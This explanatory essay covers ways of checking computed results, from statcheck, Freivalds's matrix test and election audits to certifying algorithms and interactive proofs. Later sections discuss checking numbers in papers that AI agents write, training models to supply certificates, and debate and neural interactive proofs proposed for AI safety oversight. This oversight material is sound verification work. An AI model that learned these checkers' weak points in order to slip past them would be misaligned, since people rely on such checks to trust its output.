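The errors that statcheck misses are harder to notice. It read only 67.5% of the results that people had extracted by hand from 49 articles. It generally skips tables, and it skips any result with an extra figure between the statistic and the *p*-value. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, tried it on 187 short strings and found that it could overlook a result just because a semicolon replaced a comma. It also overlooked a correlation of 1.2 with a *p*-value of 3.45, although neither number can exceed 1. Because the program leaves out whatever it cannot read, a report without flags may mean only that it checked very little. A user should therefore compare the results it read with those in the article.

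Even if statcheck read everything, it could only compare printed numbers with each other. If a researcher analysed the wrong column of data, the statistic and its *p*-value would both be wrong but would still match.

### Recomputing numbers from the data

A reader who has the data can recompute the printed numbers. *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) describes a way to do this for papers that AI agents write. For every number in the text, the agent also writes a few lines of code that calculate it from the raw data. A separate program runs the code and checks that the result rounds to the printed figure. It rejects code that simply contains the answer, or that reads a data file the agent created or changed.

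Nguyen and Bagci had agents revise papers based on ten real research projects, then randomly sampled 300 numbers that the agents had added or changed. Team members chose 122 of these, including the doubtful ones, to recompute by hand, and found 16 errors. The program had caught 14 of them but also flagged 27 correct numbers. A simpler check that looked for each printed number among the project's stored results caught only three errors, partly because a large project contains so many values that a wrong number is often close to one of them.

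In both errors the program missed, the code correctly calculated a slightly different quantity from the one in the sentence. For example, it counted 14 data series where the sentence meant 12 distinct series, because two of the 14 were variants of others. Someone has to read the sentence alongside the code to find this kind of mismatch.

The study also shows that a check works better when it runs automatically than when it is optional. Nguyen and Bagci planted up to six errors in each of 24 papers and had an agent revise the papers. With no check, an average of 3.08 errors per paper remained. When the check was optional, 2.96 remained. When it ran automatically after every edit, none remained. Review by a language model was not an adequate substitute. When a paper contained five wrong numbers, more than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of them, but the review scores fell by less than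 3.5 points out of 100.

### Freivalds's test

Recomputing everything can take too much computation. Using randomness, one can check a very common calculation, the product of two matrices, with much less. A matrix is a table of numbers. To get the entry in a given row and column of the product *AB*, one multiplies the numbers in that row of *A* by the numbers in that column of *B*, in order, and adds up the results. If both matrices have *n* rows and *n* columns, the ordinary method takes *n*³ multiplications.

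Suppose *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a producer returns a table *C* with the rows (20, 21) and (42, 51). Every entry in *C* is wrong, yet its row totals, 41 and 93, and its column totals, 62 and 72, match those of the right answer. A check based on totals therefore misses the errors, just as a trial balance misses errors that offset each other. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) notes that this problem gets worse for larger tables, because the number of entries grows much faster than the number of totals.

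In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test that adds up a random selection of columns instead of all of them:

1. Toss a coin for each column of *C* and write down 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Call this list *r*.
2. Multiply *B* by *r*, and then multiply *A* by the result.
3. Multiply *C* by *r* and compare. If the two results differ, *C* is wrong. If they agree, repeat with new coin tosses.

If *r* is (1, 0) in the example, *B* times *r* is (5, 7), and *A* times (5, 7) is (19, 43). But *C* times *r* is (20, 42), so *C* is wrong. The list (0, 1) also exposes the error, but (1, 1) misses it because it only checks the row totals, which are correct in *C*, and (0, 0) misses it because it selects no columns. Each round of the test therefore has a one in two chance of catching this error.

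The chance is at least that good for any wrong table. *A Simplified Proof For The Application Of Freivalds' Technique* (2009) starts from the fact that multiplying a table by a list of zeros and ones adds up the selected columns. If *C* is wrong, subtracting it from the true product leaves a table of errors with at least one column that is not all zeros. If the coins for all the other columns are tossed first, the last toss determines whether this column is added to the sum of the error columns already selected. Adding it changes the sum, so the sum cannot be zero both with and without it. At least one of the two outcomes of the last toss therefore exposes the error.

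A correct product always passes, and a wrong one has at most a one-half chance of passing each round. The chance that a wrong product passes 20 rounds is at most 1 in 1,048,576. For matrices with *n* rows and columns, each round takes about 3*n*² multiplications. When *n* is 1,000, that is 3 million per round and 60 million for 20 rounds. Recomputing the product the ordinary way takes a billion. Faster ways to multiply large matrices reduce this advantage but do not remove it. The best one known in 1977 took time proportional to about *n*²·⁸¹, according to *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* (2016).

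The guarantee holds only if the producer commits to *C* before anyone tosses the coins. A producer who knew that *r* would be (1, 1) could return the table in the example and be sure of passing. The test must also use exact arithmetic or allow for small rounding differences, and allowing for them can make it miss small errors.

*Maverick* (2026), a paper on checking the computations of a language model that runs on someone else's hardware, uses a version with a wider choice of random numbers. For example, if the arithmetic uses a finite number system with two billion elements and the checker picks each entry of *r* at random from all of them, a wrong product has at most a one in two billion chance of passing a single round. The paper also notes that when a table is multiplied by a single list of numbers, the test takes about as much computation as redoing the calculation.

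### Testing programs

A program usually has far too many possible inputs to test them all. A program that adds two whole numbers of 64 binary digits each has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. A passed test shows only that the program works for that input.

The simplest kind of test pairs an input with its expected output. For a sorting program, the input might be 3, 1, 2 and the expected output 1, 2, 3. In *property-based testing*, the tester instead writes a property that every output must have, and the computer checks it on many random inputs. For sorting, the property could be the full specification from the previous section. The tester doesn't have to work out the expected outputs, but if the property has a gap, such as the one that let 1, 1, 1 pass, no number of tests will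 make up for it.

Sometimes nobody knows the right output. Donaldson (2026) met this problem with the compilers that prepare graphics programs to run on a particular device. The rules for these programs let devices round numbers differently, so there is no single correct image to compare with. Donaldson's group wrote a tool that changes a graphics program in ways that should not affect the picture, then compares the images before and after. A large difference means that the compiler has a bug. The tool found bugs in every combination of graphics processor and driver that the group tested. Some were serious, including one that let a malicious web page capture the contents of other browser tabs on a Samsung phone.

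This approach, called *metamorphic testing*, checks that related inputs give outputs that are related in the expected way. Donaldson describes another example for databases. Every row of a table either meets a condition such as "*c* is greater than 5", fails it, or has no value for *c*. Three searches for these groups should together return the same rows as a search for everything. If they don't, the database has a bug, even if nobody knows what the rows should be. The test misses bugs that affect all the searches equally, such as one that always drops the table's last row.

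Random tests can also be used to estimate an upper limit on how often a program fails. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has a 0.99 chance of passing one random test and a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, chance of passing 300 in a row. So if a program passes 300 random tests, we can be 95% confident that it fails on no more than about 1% of inputs. More generally, after *n* passes without a failure, the limit is about 3/*n*. Showing that a program fails less than once in a million uses would therefore take about three million tests.

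This estimate applies only to inputs chosen in the same way as the tests. For example, a sorting program might wrongly delete repeated values, turning 3, 1, 1 into 1, 3. If a tester tries it on 300 lists of ten numbers, each number picked at random from the first billion whole numbers, the chance that any list contains a repeat is about one in 74,000. The program will almost certainly pass, and it does fail on far fewer than 1% of lists like these. But it will often fail on lists of people's ages, which commonly contain repeats.

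Choosing the inputs systematically can work better. Donaldson uses a tool based on the idea that most defects show up in some small example, so it is worth trying every case up to a certain size. There are only 341 lists of up to four items with values from 1 to 4, including the empty list. Testing them all will expose the program that deletes repeated values, but not one that fails only on lists of more than a million items. A test suite that someone else wrote may have gaps of either kind, a known problem in the coding benchmarks used to compare language models.

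### Checking a sample

The same arithmetic applies to a reader who has time to check only part of a large table. If 2% of the entries are wrong, the chance that 149 randomly chosen entries are all right is 0.98¹⁴⁹, or about 4.9%, so a reader who checks that many has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. This chance is almost the same whether the table has ten thousand entries or ten million. The calculation assumes that the reader chooses the entries at random, so it doesn't apply to checking the first page or examples that the producer offers.

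A sample can show whether errors are common but is likely to miss a rare one. If a table of a million entries contains a single error, a sample of 149 entries has about a one in 6,700 chance of including it. If the table is a matrix product, each round of Freivalds's test has at least a one in two chance of catching the same error, because every sum it compares combines about half of the entries in a row. Most tables lack the mathematical structure this test needs, so the reader should check the most important entries individually and a random sample of the rest.

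### Election audits

People can use a sample to check election software without having to trust it. In 2006 the cryptographer Ronald Rivest and John Wack, of the US standards agency NIST, proposed that voting systems should have *software independence*, meaning that an undetected fault in the software cannot cause an undetectable change in the election result. A machine that stores votes only in its memory fails this requirement, because a recount would produce the same number. A machine that scans paper ballots can meet it, because people can compare its result with the paper.

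Counting all the ballots by hand would show who won but takes a great deal of work. A *risk-limiting audit* uses a random sample and continues until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough. In one common version for two candidates, officials keep a score that starts at 1. Suppose the machine count gives the reported winner 60% of the votes. The officials draw ballots at random, returning each one before the next draw. They multiply the score by 1.2 for each ballot for the reported winner (60% divided by 50%) and by 0.8 for each ballot for the other candidate (40% divided by 50%). If the score reaches 20, they stop and confirm the result. Otherwise, they keep drawing and may eventually decide to count every ballot by hand.

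If the machines were wrong and the election was really a tie, half of the draws would multiply the score by 1.2 and half by 0.8, so on average a draw would leave it unchanged. If the reported winner had really lost, the score would tend to fall. A score that starts at 1 and cannot rise on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The audit therefore has at most a 5% chance of confirming a wrong winner, whether the cause was a bug, a hacker or a mistake in adding up the totals. This 5% is the *risk limit*, and officials can lower it by requiring a higher score.

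The amount of work depends mostly on how close the election was. If the machines are right and the winner got 60%, officials need to draw about 150 ballots on average. At 55% they need about 600, and at 51% about 15,000. In Georgia's 2020 presidential election, the candidates were about a quarter of a percentage point apart, and an audit of this kind would have required around a million draws. Officials instead counted all of the roughly five million ballots by hand. They confirmed the winner and found several thousand ballots that some counties had left out of their original totals.

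As with Freivalds's test, the random choice must come after the producer has committed to an answer. Officials therefore publish the machine results before they choose the ballots, and some roll dice in public so that nobody can predict which ballots they will draw. An audit tests only whether the right candidate won, so a machine can pass despite miscounts that don't change the winner.

The audit also depends on the paper ballots being complete and correct. If someone removed ballots from storage before the audit, or a machine printed the wrong choice and the voter did not notice, the sample could confirm a wrong result. Election officials therefore have to keep records of who handled the ballots and compare the number of ballots with the number of people who voted.

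## Asking for a certificate with the answer

Suppose a program reports that 18 is the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, meaning the largest whole number that divides both. Dividing each number by 18 leaves no remainder, but this check is only partial, because 9 would also pass it. The program can rule out any larger common divisor by also supplying 4 and −5. Since 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18, any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides 18, so it cannot be larger than 18.

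The pair (4, −5) is a *certificate*, or witness, which is extra data that makes an answer easy to check. For every input *x*, a *certifying algorithm* returns an answer *y* and a certificate *w*, and a separate checker takes all three and accepts or rejects the answer. Here *x* is the pair (252, 198), *y* is 18 and *w* is (4, −5). In their survey *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) count more than a hundred such algorithms.

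### What a valid certificate guarantees

The checker for greatest common divisors tests whether *y* divides both numbers and whether the two multipliers combine them to give *y*. If both tests pass, *y* is right, so a checker that carries them out correctly is sound. For 252 and 198, a claim of 9 fails because every combination of the two numbers is a multiple of 18, so no multipliers can give 9. A claim of 36 fails because 36 does not divide 198. The right answer, 18, also fails if it comes with the wrong multipliers, such as 4 and −4, because 4 × 252 − 4 × 198 is 216. A fault in the producer can therefore make the checker reject a right answer, but it cannot make the checker accept a wrong one.

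The producer can find the multipliers with Euclid's algorithm, which divides the larger number by the smaller and then keeps dividing the last divisor by the last remainder. For 252 and 198, the steps are 252 = 198 + 54, then 198 = 3 × 54 + 36, then 54 = 36 + 18, and 18 divides 36. Substituting backwards gives 18 = 54 − 36 = 4 × 54 − 198 = 4 × 252 − 5 × 198. The user doesn't have to know this method, or even that suitable multipliers always exist. McConnell and colleagues ask only for a simple checker and a simple proof that a valid certificate implies that the answer is correct.

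That proof matters because a plausible set of tests can accept a wrong answer. Consider a table of the lowest total toll from a starting town to every other town. A checker might test that the starting town's own cost is 0, that no road gives a cheaper way to any town than the table claims, and that each other town's cost equals the cost of some town with a road to it plus that road's toll. These tests are enough if every road has a toll. But suppose the only road out of the starting town costs £1 and leads to town U, and free roads run both ways between U and V. A table that lists every cost as 0 passes, because the free road from V accounts for U's cost and the free road from U accounts for V's. The real cost of reaching either town is £1. McConnell and colleagues prevent this error by having the producer also number the towns. A free road can then account for a town's cost only if it leads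 from a lower number to a higher one.

Some certificates also depend on an assumption about the input. If someone searches for 7 in the sorted list 2, 5, 9, 12, the neighbours 5 and 9 show that 7 is missing. The same certificate would pass for the unsorted list 2, 5, 9, 7, even though 7 is in it. Checking that the whole list is sorted would take longer than the search, so the user has to ensure this separately. The checker also needs its own copy of the input. Otherwise a faulty sorting program could overwrite the original list, and the checker would compare the output with the altered version.

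### Two-colouring

An exam office wants to hold five exams in two sessions, and no student can sit two exams at once. Some students take art and biology, and others take biology and chemistry, chemistry and drama, or drama and economics. Computer scientists would draw this as a *graph*, a set of points, some joined by lines. Each exam is a point, and a line joins any two exams that share a student. If each session is a colour, the office wants to know whether the graph is *two-colourable*, meaning that one can give each point one of two colours so that no line joins points of the same colour.

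The five exams can be split into two sessions so that no line joins two exams in the same session. The certificate is a timetable with art, chemistry and economics in the morning and biology and drama in the afternoon. The checker confirms that each of the four lines joins a morning exam to an afternoon one.

Now suppose one student takes both economics and art. No timetable works now, and the certificate is the loop from art to biology, chemistry, drama, economics and back to art. Sessions have to alternate around the loop, which is impossible with an odd number of exams. The checker confirms that the loop has odd length and that all its lines are in the graph.

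A standard method puts art in the morning, puts every exam that clashes with art in the afternoon, and keeps alternating. To produce these certificates, the program only needs to also record which exam determined the session of each new one. If two clashing exams end up in the same session, as chemistry and drama do here, the program traces both back to art. The two trails and the line between chemistry and drama form the odd loop.

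### The best answer to a linear program

A *linear program* asks for the largest or smallest value of a quantity such as 40*t* + 30*c*, where *t* and *c* must satisfy limits of a similar form. Suppose a workshop earns £40 on each table and £30 on each chair. A table takes two hours of carpentry and one of painting, and a chair takes one hour of each. The workshop has ten hours of carpentry and seven of painting. A computer program outputs a plan of three tables and four chairs, which uses all the time and earns £240. Anyone can check that the plan is possible, but that check doesn't show whether another plan would earn more.

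A pair of prices certifies that no plan can earn more than £240. If each hour of carpentry is valued at £10 and each hour of painting at £20, the time in a table is worth £40 and the time in a chair £30, exactly what they earn. No plan can therefore earn more than the available time is worth, which is 10 × £10 + 7 × £20 = £240. The prices solve a second linear program, called the *dual*, which minimises the total value of the available time while requiring the time used by each product to be worth at least its profit. If the program had recommended five tables, which earn £200, no valid prices could have given a total of £200, and the checker would have rejected the plan.

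Such a check is useful because solvers make mistakes. When asked for the smallest *x* that equals both 1 and 2, version 4.2 of the mathematics package Mathematica returned 2. Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0 = 1, which certifies the right answer, that no such *x* exists. Many solvers round numbers to save time, and McConnell and colleagues report that popular ones have failed on some problems. One remedy is for the solver to find which limits determine the optimum using rounded arithmetic. The checker then recomputes the plan and the prices from those limits with exact fractions.

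If proving that an answer is the best would take too long, a certificate may still show how far from the best it could be. McConnell and colleagues give a small example of the travelling salesman problem, in which the goal is to find the shortest round trip through a set of places. The best trip has length 10, and the dual of an easier linear program proves that no trip is shorter than 9. Someone with both numbers knows that the trip is at most one-ninth longer than necessary.

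### How LEDA came to justify its answers

In 1989 the computer scientists Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher began to build LEDA, a library of programs for graphs and geometry. In 1991 the library gained a test for whether a graph is *planar*, meaning that one can draw it without any lines crossing. The method came with a proof of correctness, and the developers tried the program on a few graphs. In 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that the program had classified as non-planar, along with a drawing of it in which no lines crossed. The developers took some days to find the bug. The method was sound, but the programmer had implemented it incorrectly.

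Mehlhorn and Näher concluded that a program should justify its answers in a way users can easily check. For a non-planar graph, a theorem of Kazimierz Kuratowski provides the certificate. Every such graph contains one of two patterns, possibly with extra points along the lines: five points all joined to each other, or three points each joined to the same three other points. The user only has to understand why the patterns are non-planar. In any connected drawing without crossings, the number of points plus the number of regions, including the outside, equals the number of lines plus 2. The five-point pattern has 10 lines, so it would need 7 regions. But each region has at least three lines on its border, and each line borders at most two regions, so there can be at most 6.

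For a planar graph, the certificate lists the lines around each point in anticlockwise order. The checker uses these lists to trace and count the regions, then tests Euler's formula, which holds for a connected graph exactly when the lists fit a drawing without crossings. The faulty 1991 program could not have certified its wrong answer that a planar graph was not planar, since no planar graph contains either pattern. If the program had been required to give a certificate, the first such answer would have exposed the bug, even if nobody had a drawing of the graph without crossings.

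In 1994 Mehlhorn and Näher found the patterns with a simple but slow program. It tried removing each line in turn and left it out if the rest was still non-planar, so that only a pattern remained. They later developed a much faster method. Producing certificates still makes the planarity program two to ten times slower, though for many other problems the extra time is negligible. In a talk also called *Certifying Algorithms*, Mehlhorn (2014) says that they adopted certificates as LEDA's design principle in 1995 and that most of its programs now supply them. Writing the checkers also exposed gaps in the specifications. One program, for instance, relied on an unstated assumption that every point in the graph had at least one line.

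### Checking a program without changing it

A user who cannot change the producer may still be able to check it. In 1989 Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed *program checking*, in which the checker may run the program on other inputs it chooses. As McConnell and colleagues describe it, the checker must, with high probability, accept if the program is right on every input and reject if the program is wrong on the input in question. If the program is right on that input but wrong on some other input, the checker may accept or reject.

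Suppose a planarity test answers only yes or no, and it classifies a graph as non-planar. A checker can remove lines one at a time, as LEDA did, running the test on each smaller graph, and then look for one of Kuratowski's patterns in what is left. If the test is always right, a pattern will remain. If the original graph was planar, no pattern can remain, so the checker rejects the answer. But if the test was right about the original graph and wrong about a smaller one, the checker may remove a line it needed and reject a correct answer.

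Later work used the same freedom to correct errors. For example, a program might multiply eight-digit numbers, keep only the last eight digits of the result, and be wrong for 1% of pairs. To multiply *x* by *y*, one can split each into a random number and the rest, have the program multiply each part of *x* by each part of *y*, and add the four results. Each multiplication is on a random pair, so the chance that any of the four is wrong is at most 4%, even if the program always fails on *x* and *y* themselves.

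McConnell and colleagues object that Blum and Kannan allow checkers to be complicated programs but still assume the checkers are correct. McConnell and colleagues instead require checkers to be simple and rely on the producer to supply the extra data.

### Proving the checker correct

LEDA's program for finding the largest *matching* in a graph has 280 lines of code, and its checker has 26. A matching is a set of connections between points in which no two connections share a point. If the points are people and the connections join those willing to work together, a matching is a way of forming pairs. The planarity program has 900 lines of code, and its checkers have 130 in total.

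A proof that a checker is correct has to cover only a few tests, while a proof that a solver is correct has to cover its whole search, including every shortcut. The checker's proof also remains valid if someone replaces the solver. Since the checker usually has less work to do, its author can write it in a slower programming language that is easier to reason about.

Until 2011 Mehlhorn's answer to who checks the checker was that checkers are too simple to get wrong. Mehlhorn and colleagues then used Isabelle, a proof assistant, to verify the checker for the matching problem. In this problem, the goal is to form as many pairs as possible of people willing to work together, with each person in at most one pair. The certificate gives each person a number, so that every willing pair either includes someone numbered 1 or consists of two people with the same number, 2 or higher. Suppose Ann, Ben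 and Cal will all work with each other, Hal will work with anyone, and Dee and Eve will work only with Hal. The certificate can number Hal 1, the trio 2, and Dee and Eve 0. Every willing pair then either includes Hal or lies within the trio. Since each person can be in only one pair, there can be at most one pair of each kind, so two pairs, such as Ann with Ben and Hal with Dee, are the most possible.

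According to Mehlhorn, the team proved that the general theorem behind this argument is true, that the checker always stops with a verdict, and that it accepts exactly those inputs that meet the theorem's conditions. The checker was an ordinary C program, and the team used verified software to translate it into a form they could reason about in Isabelle. Each acceptance therefore comes with a formal proof that the matching is the largest possible. Mehlhorn says that users have to trust only Isabelle's kernel. This is slightly too strong, because the compiler and processor used for the checker also have to work.

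### Training a model to supply certificates

A certificate protects the user however the producer works, so the producer can be a neural network that nobody fully understands. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) tested this on greatest common divisors. The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. For 212 and 159, the model should return the answer 53 and the multipliers 1 and −1. The checker needs two multiplications, one addition and two divisions to verify this output.

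Amit and colleagues compared several ways to train the model. In *transcript learning*, the model imitates examples that contain a right answer and a valid certificate, which an ordinary program can produce with Euclid's algorithm. In *annotated* transcript learning, the examples also show some of the algorithm's intermediate steps. In *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*, the model generates its own answers and certificates, and training makes it more likely to produce the ones that the checker accepts. This method needs no examples, but it works only if the model already succeeds some of the time, so they applied it after transcript learning.

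| Training | Right answers | Answers with an accepted certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none supplied |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated transcript learning | 98.6% | 96.0% |

They measured the certificate rates on 1,000 pairs that the models had not seen in training. The figures for verifier feedback are uncertain, because the paper also gives the final rate as 79.3% and gives three different starting rates (40%, 48% and 60.3%). The verifier feedback run took over a month on one graphics processor, whereas the runs that compared different amounts of annotation took about 75 minutes each.

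The annotated models did more than copy Euclid's algorithm. Their examples showed only a fixed number of steps, and the models certified more answers than they could have by carrying out only that many steps.

An answer with an accepted certificate is certain to be right, whichever model it came from. A rejection is much weaker evidence that the answer is wrong. The checker rejected 39.7% of outputs from a model trained with plain transcript learning, although only about 1.2% of its answers were wrong, so roughly 97% of the rejected answers were right. After a rejection, the user can ask the model to try again.

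The experiment was meant to show that a network can learn to supply certificates at all. It has no practical use for finding common divisors, since Euclid's algorithm supplies a valid certificate every time. Each new task would also have needed a separate model, and training is harder if no fast program can produce the examples. Amit and colleagues suggest working backwards in such cases. For example, to get a large prime *p* along with the prime factors of *p* − 1, one can choose the factors first, multiply them, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. They warn that a model trained this way may learn patterns specific to the procedure that made the examples instead of a general skill.

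### After 2024

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Its models had 6.3 million parameters, while current language models have billions, and general-purpose models now supply certificates for far harder claims. A formal proof is also a certificate, which the proof assistant's kernel checks. The Lean proofs in OpenAI's October 2026 release are examples.

The paper appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025 under the title *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*. In its latest version, Amit and colleagues describe *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards*, now a common way to train large language models, as an implementation of their verifier feedback. Both reward whatever a checker accepts, but in the newer method the checker often just compares the model's final answer with a stored correct one. That works in training but doesn't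 help a user who asks a new question, which has no stored answer.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that the classical guarantees assume a checker that carries out every step exactly, but a person may misjudge even a clearly spelled-out check. With a certificate such as (4, −5), the user can avoid this problem by having a short program do the arithmetic.

The framework of Amit and colleagues also covers checkers that question the producer over several rounds, which can work for some claims that have no known short certificate. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) proposes using such exchanges for AI safety, in a form that keeps the work manageable for both an honest producer and the checker. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) applies related methods to evaluating models.

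## When no short certificate exists

With two exam sessions, either answer has a short certificate: a timetable if the exams fit, and an odd loop of clashes if they don't. With three sessions, a timetable still shows that the exams fit, but nobody knows of a kind of short certificate that always exists when they don't.

Computer scientists usually describe this difference with logical formulas. Each variable in a formula is true or false, and a solution is a choice of values that meets every condition. Suppose the conditions are "*x* or *y*", "(not *x*) or *y*" and "(not *y*) or *z*". Setting *y* and *z* to true is a solution, as anyone can confirm by reading the conditions. Adding a fourth condition, "(not *y*) or (not *z*)", leaves no solution, because the first two conditions require *y* to be true and the last two then require *z* to be both true and false. This argument is short because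 the formula is small, but a formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations of values, and ruling them all out may take a very long argument.

The question "Does this formula have a solution?" belongs to *NP*, the class of yes-or-no questions in which every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the checking time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its cube. The question "Does this formula have no solution?" belongs to *co-NP*, the class in which every "no" has such a certificate. In this case, the certificate is a solution. The question about two exam sessions is in both classes. Most researchers expect that NP and co-NP differ, but nobody has proved it. If they do differ, some formulas without solutions have no short certificate showing this in any system.

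*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Anyone can check a proposed group by looking up 44,850 friendships. Nobody knows of a comparably short list that would show that no such group exists.

### Very large proofs of impossibility

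Some impossibility claims do have short proofs. For example, it is impossible to colour each of the numbers 1 to 5 red or blue so that adding two numbers of the same colour, or a number to itself, never gives a number of that colour. If 1 is red, then 2 must be blue, because 1 + 1 = 2, and 4 must be red, because 2 + 2 = 4. Then 3 must be blue, because 1 + 3 = 4. But 5 cannot be red, because 1 + 4 = 5, or blue, because 2 + 3 = 5. A machine-checked proof of this in *PBLean* (2026) takes 17 lines.

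In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled a similar question about sums of squares. They showed that one can colour the numbers 1 to 7,824 with two colours so that no three numbers of the same colour satisfy *a*² + *b*² = *c*², but that one cannot do this for 1 to 7,825. The number of ways to colour 7,825 numbers has 2,356 digits. Their software divided the problem into about a million cases and wrote a proof for each. Each line of a proof adds a condition that follows from earlier ones, and the last line is a contradiction.

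The whole proof took up about 200 terabytes, so the researchers published a much smaller file from which anyone can regenerate it. *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (2026) reports that regenerating the proof takes about 13,000 core-hours and checking it takes about 16,000, which together would keep a single processor core busy for more than three years. Another group later checked the proof again with a formally verified program. Checking a proof this large takes a lot of computing time, but it still means that nobody has to trust the software that did the search.

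The paper on voters, by contrast, uses software that checks each proof, records a short fingerprint of the file and then deletes the file. A reader who doubts the result must regenerate the proofs, and can use the fingerprints to confirm that they match the originals. *Computer-assisted graph theory* (2025) describes a 224-gigabyte proof that none of three graphs contains 128 points all joined to each other. This is the same kind of claim as the one about Facebook friends.

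The checker receives only a formula, so it still cannot detect an error in how the claim was translated into that formula. *Certified computations on no-three-in-line problems* (2026) concerns sets of points in a cube with no three on a line, but the checker has no information about cubes or lines. The paper therefore tests the translation separately, for example by requiring the solution to include each set of three points on a line in turn and confirming that the formula then has no solution.

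### Questioning the producer

In an *interactive proof*, a checker asks the producer random questions, which can sometimes avoid the need for a huge proof. In the best-known example, the producer claims that two graphs are different even ignoring the labels on their points. Nobody knew a short certificate for this claim when Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson devised this proof in the 1980s.

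Suppose one graph is a single loop through six points and the other is two separate triangles. Both have six points and six lines, and every point lies on two lines. Each round goes as follows:

1. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the graphs.
2. The checker shuffles the labels on its points at random and sends the result to the producer.
3. The producer answers which graph it came from.
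4. The checker rejects the claim if the answer is wrong.

The producer can always answer correctly here, because shuffling labels never turns one loop into two triangles. Now suppose the claim is false and both graphs are single loops, one joining the points in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and back to 1, and the other in the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4, 6 and back to 1. There are 60 ways to join six labelled points in a single loop, and shuffling gives each with equal probability, whichever graph the checker chose. The producer therefore can't infer the coin toss from the shuffled graph, and any answer has a one in two chance of being right. Since the checker tosses a new coin each round, the chance of answering correctly in all ten rounds is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

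Only the producer has to work out how the graphs differ, which may take a great deal of computation if they are large. But unlike a certificate, the record of this exchange is of little use to anyone else, because a producer who learned the coin tosses in advance could give ten right answers even if the claim were false. A later reader could not detect this from the record.

### What questioning adds, and what it costs

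Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs can settle exactly the questions in *PSPACE*, a result known as IP = PSPACE. These are the questions a computer can answer, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. They include everything in NP and co-NP, so a checker can question a prover to confirm that a formula has no solution.

*Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #3SAT* (Goenka and Jhanwar, 2026) explains the *sum-check protocol*, a central method that checks a claim about how many solutions a formula has. A claim that there are no solutions lacks a short certificate. The protocol first turns the formula into arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The formula "*x* and *y*" becomes *xy*, which is 1 only when both are true. Adding up *xy* over all four combinations of 0 and 1 gives 1, the number of solutions.

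The producer first adds up the formula over *y* only, writing *T* for *x*, and sends the result, *T* × 0 + *T* × 1 = *T*. The checker puts in 0 and 1 for *T* and confirms that the two values add up to the claimed count of 1. The checker then picks a random number for *x*, say 5, which makes the expression equal to 5. The producer sends the next expression, 5*T*, where *T* now stands for *y*, and the checker confirms that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 5. The checker picks a random number for *y*, say 3, which makes this expression equal to 15. The checker then works out *xy* directly from the formula and also gets 5 × 3 = 15.

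If the producer falsely claims two solutions, the values of its first expression at 0 and 1 must add up to 2, so it has to send something other than *T*, such as 2*T*. At 5, 2*T* gives 10 instead of 5, so the producer has to defend another false number. It can send 10*T* next, which gives 30 at 3, but the checker's own calculation gives 15. The producer would have gotten past the first step only if the checker had picked 0, where *T* and 2*T* agree. In practice, the checker picks from a huge range of numbers, and both sides do the arithmetic modulo a large prime. For a formula with 100 variables and 1,000 conditions of up to three variables each, the chance of accepting a false count is below one in 10²⁶.

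The checker's work grows in proportion to the numbers of variables and conditions, but the producer's standard method sums over every combination of values of the remaining variables. With 100 variables, there are about 10³⁰ combinations. The original definition of an interactive proof puts no limit on the producer's computing power, but a language model that cannot do the calculation cannot convince the checker, even if its answer is right.

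*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2025) describes a result by Brown-Cohen and colleagues about debates between two producers who can each do only a practical amount of computation. Under certain assumptions, such a debate can verify any calculation of practical length with a fixed number of questions to a human judge.

### Neural interactive proofs

In the classical protocols, someone designs the checker's questions in advance. That is difficult for a task such as judging whether a program does what an English description asks. Hammond and Adam-Day let neural networks play both parts, so the checker learns what to ask from examples with known answers. They compare several protocols:

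| Protocol | Producers | Exchange | Questions it can settle in theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| adp | one | one message, then a verdict | NP |
| mac | two, opposed | one message each, then a verdict | MA |
| debate | two, opposed | several rounds | PSPACE |
| nip | one | several rounds | PSPACE |
| mnip | two, with the same aim | several rounds | NEXP |

MA is like NP, but the checker may toss coins. NEXP allows certificates whose length grows exponentially with the input. The mnip protocol can check claims in NEXP because the two producers cannot communicate during questioning, so the checker can compare their answers. Hammond and Adam-Day also introduce *zero-knowledge* versions of nip and mnip, in which the checker should learn nothing except whether the claim is true.

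*Neural Interactive Proofs* proves that the best strategies in the nip game correspond to valid interactive proofs. Strategies are judged on the worst possible input. The checker chooses its strategy first, and the producer then adapts to it. Ordinary training only reduces the average error on examples, so the theorem does not guarantee that a trained checker is sound.

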